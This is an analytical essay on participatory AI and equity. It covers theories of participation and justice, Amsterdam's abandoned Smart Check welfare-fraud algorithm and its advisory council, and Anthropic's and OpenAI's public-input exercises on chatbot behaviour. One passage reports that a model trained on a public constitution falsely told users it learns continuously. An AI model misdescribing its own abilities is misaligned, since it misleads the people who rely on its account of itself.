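An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute refers to a "conceptual muddle" around participatory AI. A sceptic could go further and say that if every author defines the terms differently, nobody is making a mistake and people are just talking past each other. Birhane and colleagues give this view some support by calling a universal definition of participatory AI futile, because the term covers everything from improving data quality to redistributing power.

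Birhane and colleagues describe three overlapping types of participation with different purposes, rather than giving a single definition. Some projects use participants to improve a dataset or model, usually through small tasks that someone else has defined. Others use surveys, focus groups or joint design sessions to improve the design process, but leave the organisers in charge of the overall goals. In the third type, which they call collective exploration, a community organises the work around its own needs and can abandon the project. This type is rare in AI, which they attribute to the field's emphasis on speed, efficiency and beating earlier results.

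One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed words. In the housing case, people could ask whether forty tenants filled in the form, whether a tenant who works nights and speaks little English could have done so, whether the answers changed the ranking, and whether damp flats now get repairs sooner. Any one of these could be true while the others were false. Which one to call "inclusion" is a verbal question, but under any definition it is a mistake to assume that damp flats get repairs sooner because forty tenants filled in the form.

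Unclear definitions can also create a mismatch between what advocates of inclusion want and what projects deliver, according to Park. A disability charity that agrees to help with "inclusive design" may expect a vote on the product. If it gets a ninety-minute focus group instead, it has lost time and goodwill to a misunderstanding that one sentence in the invitation could have prevented.

### Equal participation as a part of justice

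Some philosophers would object that participation and equity cannot be separated, because justice consists of being able to participate as an equal. In the best-known version of this view, Nancy Fraser's *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World* (2005) defines justice as "parity of participation", meaning social arrangements that allow everyone to take part in social life as peers.

Fraser identifies three kinds of obstacle to parity. Maldistribution means people lack the resources to deal with others as equals. Misrecognition means institutions give some groups a lower status. Misrepresentation is a political obstacle, such as an electoral system that unfairly shuts out minorities. In its most serious form, which Fraser calls misframing, a community draws its boundaries so that some people cannot make claims on it at all. A government would arguably be misframing if it consulted only citizens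 about a benefits algorithm that also scored migrants.

Fraser's view seriously challenges any account of equity that considers only who gets what. The engineer who corrected the housing software without speaking to a tenant made repairs fairer. But on Fraser's view, even if every block now waited the same time, tenants could still have a complaint about justice because they had no say over a system that governs their homes.

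But Fraser means much more by "participation" than taking part in a project. She means having the resources, status and political standing of a peer across the whole of social life, which attending a workshop doesn't provide. She also insists that the three obstacles are distinct, although they usually occur together. Fixing the voting rules on a panel, for example, doesn't help a member who cannot afford to miss a shift. Her theory makes equal participation part of justice, but a participatory project can still be unjust, so the theory if anything gives organisers more to check.

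*Justice as Parity of Participation* (Blue, Rosol and Fast, 2019) uses Fraser's theory to extend Arnstein's ladder. It keeps the ladder's focus on power and adds questions about whether minority viewpoints get respect, who framed the issue, and whether anyone is tackling unequal wealth and resources. It advises planners to involve the relevant people at the appropriate scale, value views other than the dominant ones, and respond to economic inequality.

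Their examples come from public discussions of climate change, including World Wide Views on Global Warming and the Alberta Climate Dialogue. According to the American Planning Association's *Revisiting Arnstein's Ladder*, a summary of the paper, both had an inflexible climate agenda that helped push diverse viewpoints aside. Participants therefore lacked agenda control. The paper's lead author had helped design, run or evaluate the events, so she knew them in detail but was less independent in judging them. According to the summary, the different parts of justice can also conflict, and giving excluded groups a voice will not always lead to progressive outcomes.

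Fraser's theory also faces a problem of circularity, because participation requires the equality it is supposed to produce. Calder (2011), in *Inclusion and Participation*, discusses this problem, which the political theorist Kevin Olson calls the "paradox of enablement". People are meant to use participation to challenge injustice and win equal standing, but those with the most to challenge are the least able to participate as equals.

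Calder adds that people who are already included usually set the terms on which others may join. After 1997, the British government promoted participation as a cure for "social exclusion", often by pressing people into paid work through schemes they had no part in designing. Calder doesn't dismiss participation, but he argues that societies have to deal with social and economic injustice first, or at least at the same time, because no democratic procedure can deal with it alone.

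If Calder is right, equity must at least partly come before participation, contrary to the popular belief that participation leads to equity. A fee and an interpreter can enable a tenant to attend a meeting, but they can't give her the director's education or remove her fear that complaining will put her tenancy at risk.

### Present but not heard

Iris Marion Young, the political philosopher who wrote *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), distinguished between two types of exclusion, as Chambers (2007) explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*. External exclusion keeps people out of a discussion, while internal exclusion happens when they are present but others give little weight to what they say.

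Internal exclusion often works through unspoken rules about the proper way to talk. Many people treat calm, literal argument as neutral and rational, and take anger, storytelling or unfamiliar ways of speaking less seriously. According to Chambers, Young objected to this for several reasons. Speakers can use a calm manner to disguise self-interest as neutrality. The people judged not neutral enough mostly come from less powerful groups. Emotion and metaphor can also help a speaker reach a particular audience, which improves understanding. Young thought greetings mattered too, because participants need to acknowledge the people they are trying to persuade.

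This could happen in an AI project, where designers eventually have to turn what people say into data or rules. At a meeting about the housing software, a finance officer might give the average cost of a visit, while a mother describes her son's cough. The officer's figure can go straight into a formula. Unless somebody works out what the mother's account implies for the ranking, it will be left out, even if everyone was polite to her.

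Young would also reject the idea that belonging to a group is enough for inclusion. In her book chapter *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she argues that an inclusive process must take account of how people's social positions affect their opportunities and what they know, not just formally include everyone in the same way. She saw these differences as a resource because people in different positions can correct one another's biases and predict a policy's effects more accurately.

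Young was answering critics who feared that politics based on gender, race or sexuality would divide the public into selfish camps. She replied that most of these movements were asking for fair treatment rather than recognition of a shared identity. Members of a social group have a similar position in relation to others, but they often disagree about politics and may have conflicting interests. An AI team that recruits one wheelchair user therefore has good reason not to assume that it has heard from disabled people in general.

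Young's account clarifies the difference between participation and inclusion. Someone can attend and speak at every meeting and still experience internal exclusion, and attendance records won't show this. Internal exclusion is hard to tell apart from losing an argument. A participant whose proposal fails may feel ignored even when the others considered it carefully and had good reasons to reject it, so feeling ignored is a reason to look at how the discussion went, but it doesn't prove exclusion.

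### Is a little participation better than none?

A practical developer might accept all this and still say that asking people something is better than asking them nothing. Data & Society argues that AI built without the participation of affected people is more likely to rest on flawed assumptions that leave people without pay or benefits. A short survey showing that many claimants have old phones could prevent a benefits app from failing them, even though the survey gave them no power. Park observes that most projects have modest aims anyway, such as making a product useful to more people and avoiding the more obvious harms of biased algorithms. A focus group may be enough to meet those aims.

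Political philosophers have had a similar argument about public deliberation. Young raised several objections to deliberation on behalf of activists, and Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defended it and challenged activism in return. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, agreed that the deliberative ideal would require fundamental changes to political institutions and the distribution of resources. But he complained that theorists had offered little guidance to people who have to act before those changes happen, and set out an ethics for them. The same idea helps the developer, who has to ask tenants about damp even though society is not yet just.

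Whether a little participation is better than none depends partly on who gains from it. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, examine how this could happen with image-generating AI, which often misrepresents minorities. They imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese cultural activist. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts so that its system will depict Vietnamese culture more accurately.

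Suppose it succeeds. The company can put the improved system behind a paywall and charge Thuy's community for something their own knowledge made possible. People with poor internet connections may not be able to use it. Accurate pictures in advertisements may make Vietnamese people more visible without improving anyone's income or political power. Thuy's community could end up worse off. A textbook publisher that used to pay Vietnamese consultants might generate its pictures instead, and more realistic images could help people create impersonations or violent content.

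Dalal and colleagues say that Thuy is fictional and that they based the scenario on their experience as researchers. The scenario shows how participation could harm a marginalised group or benefit mainly the model's owner, but not how often either happens. Some of the risks are already known from real projects, including several cited in the paper that exposed participants to demeaning AI-generated content. Dalal and colleagues still want marginalised communities to participate, but they ask developers to be more open about who is likely to benefit and what those benefits depend on.

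Sloane and colleagues (2022) give a real example of poor terms. They report that Google responded to concerns about unbalanced datasets by sending contractors into the streets to collect selfies and signed consent forms from members of minority groups in return for small rewards. They add that people in such projects often get partial or deceptive information, or offers they are in no position to refuse. Because more balanced data can reduce a system's errors for the groups it used to fail, a project like this could make a system more equitable while mistreating the people who supplied the selfies.

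A small amount of participation can also get in the way of something better. Birhane and colleagues describe the criticism that enthusiasm for participation crowds out more suitable ways of achieving equity. They also describe how British colonial administrators in the 1920s governed through local chiefs and existing customs, which made colonial rule appear participatory while obliging local people to obey it. In Grand Rapids, by contrast, residents stopped the sale of a golf course by protesting, though nobody had consulted them. They might have protested less if the city had offered them a few seats on a committee about the sale.

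The case for limited participation is therefore strongest when taking part places little burden on people, the organisers are honest about how little power they offer, and participants remain free to oppose the project in other ways.

### Private participation and democratic decisions

Birhane and colleagues think there are some decisions a company should not use participants to make, however well it treats them. In a democracy, citizens hold rights, decision-makers answer to them, and political authority ultimately belongs to them. Members of a company's advisory panel are in a much weaker position, because the company can usually choose who sits on it, what it discusses and when it ends. Birhane and colleagues conclude that participation organised by private bodies cannot stand in for democratic politics, particularly on matters of major public concern or where the state uses force to uphold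 the law.

Suppose a company selling facial recognition to the police convenes a panel of twelve residents, who all approve of the product. The residents may be thoughtful and well informed, but the people the police later stop did not choose them and cannot remove them, so they have no obvious reason to accept the panel's approval as permission. They would have more reason to accept a law passed by an elected parliament, even if they had voted for the losing side. The objection is much weaker when a company asks its customers which features they want, because nobody's rights depend on the answer.

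Democratic institutions also leave people out. Children and many migrants cannot vote, and neither can people abroad affected by an exported AI system, a problem Fraser calls misframing. Calder points out that no democracy could have chosen its first voters by democratic vote. Participatory projects can reach some of the people elections leave out and pass on what they say to governments and regulators. That is a good reason to run them, but it doesn't give a company the authority to decide for those people.

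Elections also give people little control over a particular piece of software. The housing department in the earlier example may answer to an elected council, but few people choose a councillor based on the threshold for a same-day repair. Birhane and colleagues object to participation replacing democratic decisions, so their objection still allows participation alongside those decisions. A council could set the rules for using such software by public vote and give tenants a formal role in deciding what counts as urgent.

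## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm: a council of affected people that could advise but not stop

When Amsterdam built an algorithm to check welfare applications, people on benefits could already comment on the city's plans through an official body, the Participation Council. The council heard about the algorithm in late 2021 and advised the city in March 2022 to abandon it. The city removed some of the data the council had objected to, carried on, and tried the system on real applicants in 2023. It then gave up because it could not be sure that the system didn't discriminate.

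### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. While they are being investigated, applicants may have to wait for money they need.

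City officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. They wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a higher share of them. They projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. Anyone who receives too much in benefits has to repay the excess, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

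The officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

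For Smart Check, the city chose a type of model that lets people see how it arrives at a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 would be candidates for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer would then check whether the case needed investigating, another would investigate it, and an employee of a different department would make the final decision.

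The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two problems with this data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The labels were also partly subjective, so if earlier investigators had been harder on some groups, the model could learn to do the same.

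### Who sat on the Participation Council

Dutch law requires municipalities to involve people on benefits in the running of the welfare system. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), a municipal ordinance, set up the Participation Council for this purpose. The council could have up to 15 members, and at least a third of the seats were reserved for individual clients of the welfare system. The other seats were for candidates from organisations that represented clients, including trade unions. The city's executive (the mayor and aldermen) appointed the members, normally on the Participation Council's own nomination.

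The terms were good by the standards of most consultations. Members received office space, the help of a secretary and an allowance for expenses. The executive also had to make sure that membership did not harm anyone's position as a client, which was important because members might criticise the department that paid their benefits. The ordinance aimed for a membership that mirrored the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, though fifteen people could not reflect their full range of views.

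The council could advise the executive on any aspect of welfare policy, whether or not it was asked. The executive had to explicitly consider the advice but did not have to follow it. That puts the council close to consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

The council's purposes under the ordinance were to monitor the quality of services and to widen support for carrying out the law. The second purpose is in tension with giving independent advice, because the council may find that a policy it is supposed to build support for doesn't deserve it.

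### What the council asked for and what it got

City employees first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after work on it began. They explained its purpose, the data it used and the checks for bias, then took questions. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. The members did not change their minds after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

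City employee Goelzer (2024) gives the city's own account of the project in *Slimme Check*, on the municipal research site Openresearch.amsterdam. The article lists three objections behind the council's advice to stop. The table compares these objections and the advice with what the city did before the pilot.

| The council's position | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Treating age as a risk factor for fraud is discriminatory | Removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, and used fewer variables overall |
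| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | Took more care to show that it used the data responsibly, but still planned to score every application |
| The city uses algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control | Listed Smart Check on the public register in spring 2023, and told the elected city council about it in the month set for the start of the pilot |
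| The project should stop | Continued |

The council had some influence, since the designers had considered using age and took it out after members objected. But the council affected only how the system worked, and its main request was about whether the system should exist. It could give advice on that question, but the executive decided it. The Citizen Budget Advisors in Grand Rapids had no more formal power but achieved more because managers there chose to follow their advice.

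The strength of the proportionality objection depends on what the system was for. The council pointed out that only around 3% of applications are fraudulent, so the city would profile 1,000 applicants to find about 30 dishonest ones. If the aim was also to catch honest mistakes before they turned into debts, more of those applicants could benefit. Caseworkers also read all 1,000 applications anyway. But the city could have helped people avoid mistakes without giving each of them a risk score or putting some through an unpleasant investigation.

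Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that members feared another scandal. That is unfair to their letter, whose arguments about rights and proportionality don't depend on emotion. Henk Kroon, who helps people on benefits at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, had a more practical worry, that a computer system would make mistakes harder to correct because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls".

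The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Of the four, only the council represented the people the model would score, and it opposed the project.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

The city planned to test the model for bias, so it needed a definition of fairness. The table shows how the first version of the model performed on four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated.

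| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged about 530, 177 of them wrongly. More non-Dutch people would have faced a needless investigation, but a flag was also more likely to be correct if the applicant was not Dutch. This was possible because a larger share of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, going by the city's own labels. The figures imply about 60%, compared with about 47%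 of Dutch applications.

When groups differ in this way, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another, as Lighthouse Reports points out. City officials chose the second measure, known as the false positive share, because they thought the harm lay in being wrongly investigated and that every group should bear the same amount of it. They rejected the fourth measure because they thought it was about the efficiency of the predictions, not the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

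This was a reasonable choice, but the city could not have made it on statistics alone. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, said that questions such as what bias is and when profiling is justified are "where politics comes in, or ethics". People on benefits know better than most officials what an investigation is like. The city consulted some of them about the model, but its officials decided what would count as fair.

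### The first tests and the correction

In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's advice, the city's analysts ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Human experts then rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

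The model did not use nationality or gender, but other information about a person can be associated with both. It can also be associated with age, so removing age from the model's inputs, the clearest change the council achieved, could not by itself guarantee that the model would treat age groups equally.

The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

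To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and problems with an application. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

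The team had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The nationality gap had also widened considerably on the fourth measure, the share of flags that were wrong.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, thought this sort of correction could never be complete. He argued that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole but unfair to migrant women, and that if the city fixed that, the model could still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each smaller group would be harder to check. His argument applies to human decisions too, but it shows that a single fairness test can establish little.

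### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model between the spring and late summer of 2023. The journalists found that the model failed on both fairness and accuracy. It was meant to reduce the number of investigations but led to more of them, and these were hardly any more likely to find something wrong than before.

The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged too, a bias the city had not checked for in its own analysis.

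Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. The model had been trained on data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, so a cut-off of 0.56 probably flagged too many people when the city used it on ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off. Lighthouse had no similarly simple explanation for why the nationality bias reversed.

### Who ended it, and why

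In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the city stop using Smart Check. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The project team disagreed and wanted more time, perhaps another year, to test and improve the model.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, had to make the decision. In late November he told the city council he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. A few months later he added that he would have found it very difficult to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city council discussed the evaluation in February and March 2024 and endorsed his decision on 17 April. The city roughly estimated that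 the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted 20 months after asking for it, but probably didn't cause it. The city carried on after receiving the council's advice and stopped after seeing the pilot's results, which suggests that it stopped because of the results. If the pilot had gone well, the city would very likely have continued despite the council's advice. The council's opposition may have helped by making it politically riskier for Groot Wassink to defend a doubtful result.

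### Two accounts of the same project

The city and the journalists agree that the council advised against the project and that the designers removed variables in response, but they disagree about how much the council's involvement mattered. The article on Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the algorithm and that the council could "participate meaningfully". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* mentions the council as one of many safeguards the city tried, and stresses that its members "sharply criticized the project".

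"Crucial" is hard to justify even for the development phase, since the people who supposedly played this role wanted development to end. The article adds that the city council shared the Participation Council's concerns, "ultimately leading to the discontinuation" of Smart Check. But shared concerns don't show that the Participation Council influenced the city council, and by the article's own chronology the alderman had stopped the project months before the city council voted.

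A shorter description by the city is more misleading. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, written for civil servants, presents Smart Check as an example to learn from and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm. It mentions that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had told the city to do so. This comes close to participation-washing, though it is hard to accuse the city of hiding the advice, since its longer article reports the advice in detail.

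The two sides also disagree about the pilot's results:

| | The city's account | The journalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Appeared to perform better than the old method | No better than caseworkers |
| Wrong flags | Fewer than before | Too many people wrongly flagged |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Biased against women and Dutch nationals |

Different ways of counting could explain some of the disagreement about wrong flags. Suppose caseworkers flagged 70 of every 1,000 applications, 40 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 100, 55 of them wrongly. The proportion of flags that were wrong would fall from 57% to 55%, but 15 more people would be needlessly investigated. This can't be the whole explanation, because the city's article refers to the number of wrong flags as well as the proportion.

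The comparison with caseworkers is also less reliable than either account suggests, because the two accounts conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

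The accounts of bias disagree less than they seem to. In a hypothetical case where the model flagged a tenth of the 1,600 applications, half of them wrongly, there would be 80 wrong flags. If equal numbers of men and women had applied, a 22% gap would mean about 44 women and 36 men wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A city could therefore measure a gap and still be unable to tell whether its model discriminated. De Koning similarly said that the city could not "definitely" rule discrimination out.

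The journalists' account is more convincing because they published their figures and code, while the city's article gives no figures for the pilot. Their evidence still has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Stopping did not make the old system fair

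When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human officials, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

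Berkers and Chen have a strong case. After the correction and before the pilot, the model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers on the city's chosen measure. If it had performed as well on real applicants, following the council's advice would have kept a less equitable system in place. Affected people can be right about their own experience and still oppose something that would treat them more fairly. But the pilot gave the council no reason to regret its advice, because the model turned out to be biased in the same direction as the caseworkers.

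Van der Vliet said the council had always maintained that the old system discriminated. But she and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the many documents recipients had to provide, and the city's distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. IJmker recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. All of these ideas might have done more for equity than a better way of choosing whom to investigate, but the city had already decided which problem to solve before the council first heard about Smart Check.

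Some of those problems are also beyond the city's control. A spokesperson told the journalists that Amsterdam had tried for years to base its welfare policy on trust, but that the national system "creates distrust" and obliges municipalities to punish people.

### What happened to the council

The Participation Council no longer existed when the city council endorsed the end of Smart Check in April 2024. The executive had proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, a few weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement, and the city council agreed in January. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. There is no evidence that the city was punishing its critics, and the rules had always required an evaluation every three years.

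For about a year, the city consulted organisations that represented people on benefits, with no ordinance setting out how. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then established a new Advisory Council of six to twelve members. It has the same basic power as the Participation Council it succeeded, in that the executive must weigh its advice but can reject it. It gets more practical help, including staff to explain policy and write up its advice. But the executive chose its first members, appoints its chair and can dismiss members for poor performance or other serious reasons. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The reason given in the ordinance is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who advised against Smart Check.

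In October 2025 the city widened the membership again. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) allows people with relevant expertise or close contact with clients to join. The city aims to keep at least six places, half the seats on a full council, for clients and their organisations.

The old council's complaint about democratic control has since become a legal question. European privacy law generally bans decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect someone, unless legislation specifically allows them. In March 2024, the Dutch government's lawyers concluded that selecting a person for extra checks based on a profile probably falls under this ban. Seven months later, the data protection authority took a more lenient view, provided that public bodies met five conditions, such as testing for discrimination and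 giving humans a meaningful role. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, the legal scholar Çapkurt (2025) disputes the authority's reasoning and uses Smart Check as one of her two cases. She is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project. On the stricter reading, a city would need a law permitting another Smart Check before it could build one.

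## Public input on how ChatGPT and Claude should behave

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to a whole system, though the city could overrule it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have asked the public more narrowly how a chatbot should behave. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. In 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked a chatbot's answers. Both companies chose the question and kept the power to make the final decision.

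### Anthropic: from votes to training rules

Anthropic trains Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, which relies on a set of written principles called a constitution. A grader model picks which of two possible answers to a prompt better fits a principle. Anthropic uses many of these judgements to train Claude to prefer answers that fit the principles. Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution that Claude used in 2023. The company acknowledged in its post *Collective Constitutional AI* that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

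Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation. The organisation explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles are easier for the public to understand and change than other training methods. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them by race, which its tools did not cover. Participants also had to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, many people sent in confused or off-topic statements.
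2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements on Polis, an online platform. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it considered duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. That left 275.
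4. The researchers ranked these statements by how widely participants agreed with them, and took the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's constitution contained 95, and they thought training was more likely to work with a similar number.
5. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished public constitution had 75 principles.

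The ranking in the fourth step used two groups that Polis had formed according to how participants voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of both groups agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 95% of the larger group agreed but only 40% of the smaller one did, the score was 0.38. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a statement with the second score would fail even though about three-quarters of all participants agreed with it.

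*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, because the smaller group could block a statement. But the score does not protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. If 5% of each group were wheelchair users, and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 and pass easily.

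### What the public's rules changed

About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people. It also tended to encourage good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often discouraged bad behaviour.

The organisers' opening statements included one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and one about respecting non-Western perspectives, but after the vote neither appeared in the public constitution. Anthropic's version had four principles about avoiding offence or harm to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. Only Americans voted, so the people those principles concerned had no chance to speak up for them.

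Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, so any difference in their results must have come from the constitutions. Raters talked to the models and chose the answers they preferred. Each model's wins and losses determined its Elo rating, a type of score also used in chess.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
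| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Stereotype bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The models were equally capable. Huang and colleagues describe the gap in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference. Either way, the gap is small, because under the usual Elo formula a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

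The bias test asks a model questions without giving it enough information to answer, and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. For example, if a model is told only that an old man and a young man are in a phone shop and is asked which of them is bad with technology, it should answer that it can't tell. The public constitution lowered bias most for disability and physical appearance, and its principle about disabled people may explain part of this. Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small". The result is evidence of more equitable behaviour in one respect, but the test did not involve disabled people using the chatbot or measure whether it served them well.

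Voters may not have expected that the model trained on the public's rules would match Americans' answers to opinion polls slightly less well than the other model did, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may not want a chatbot to repeat their own politics back to them, but the result shows that a model can follow rules chosen by a representative group without giving representative answers.

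A principle that favoured answers showing "learning from mistakes and improvement" had a stranger result. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said that it learned continuously, while the other model correctly said that it did not. The people who voted for this idea presumably wanted a chatbot that improved rather than one that only claimed to. Rewriting a wish as a training instruction can change its meaning, and the participants did not check the rewritten versions.

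### Less bias does not show that participants had power

Training uses the text of the principles regardless of who wrote them, so the model would have had the same bias scores if an Anthropic employee had written the same 75 principles alone. Participants could also have had complete control and voted for rules that made the model more biased. The scores are therefore evidence about the rules, and measuring the participants' influence requires evidence of what the company did with those rules afterwards.

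In their instructions, the organisers told participants that they would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and that the AI would be "widely used". They did use the rules this way, but the chatbot was a research model that Anthropic had trained for the experiment. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Anthropic report that the company released it.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, write that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models. They place the exercise at the consultative end of the scale. Anthropic already had about half of the public's ideas, so it did not reject everything else people voted for, but it took little from the other half. Participants had very little influence over the Claude that people use, though they had a great deal over the experimental model.

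### OpenAI: from rankings to proposed changes

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that early insights "directly informed some modifications". *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, larger effort to turn people's preferences into changes to the document.

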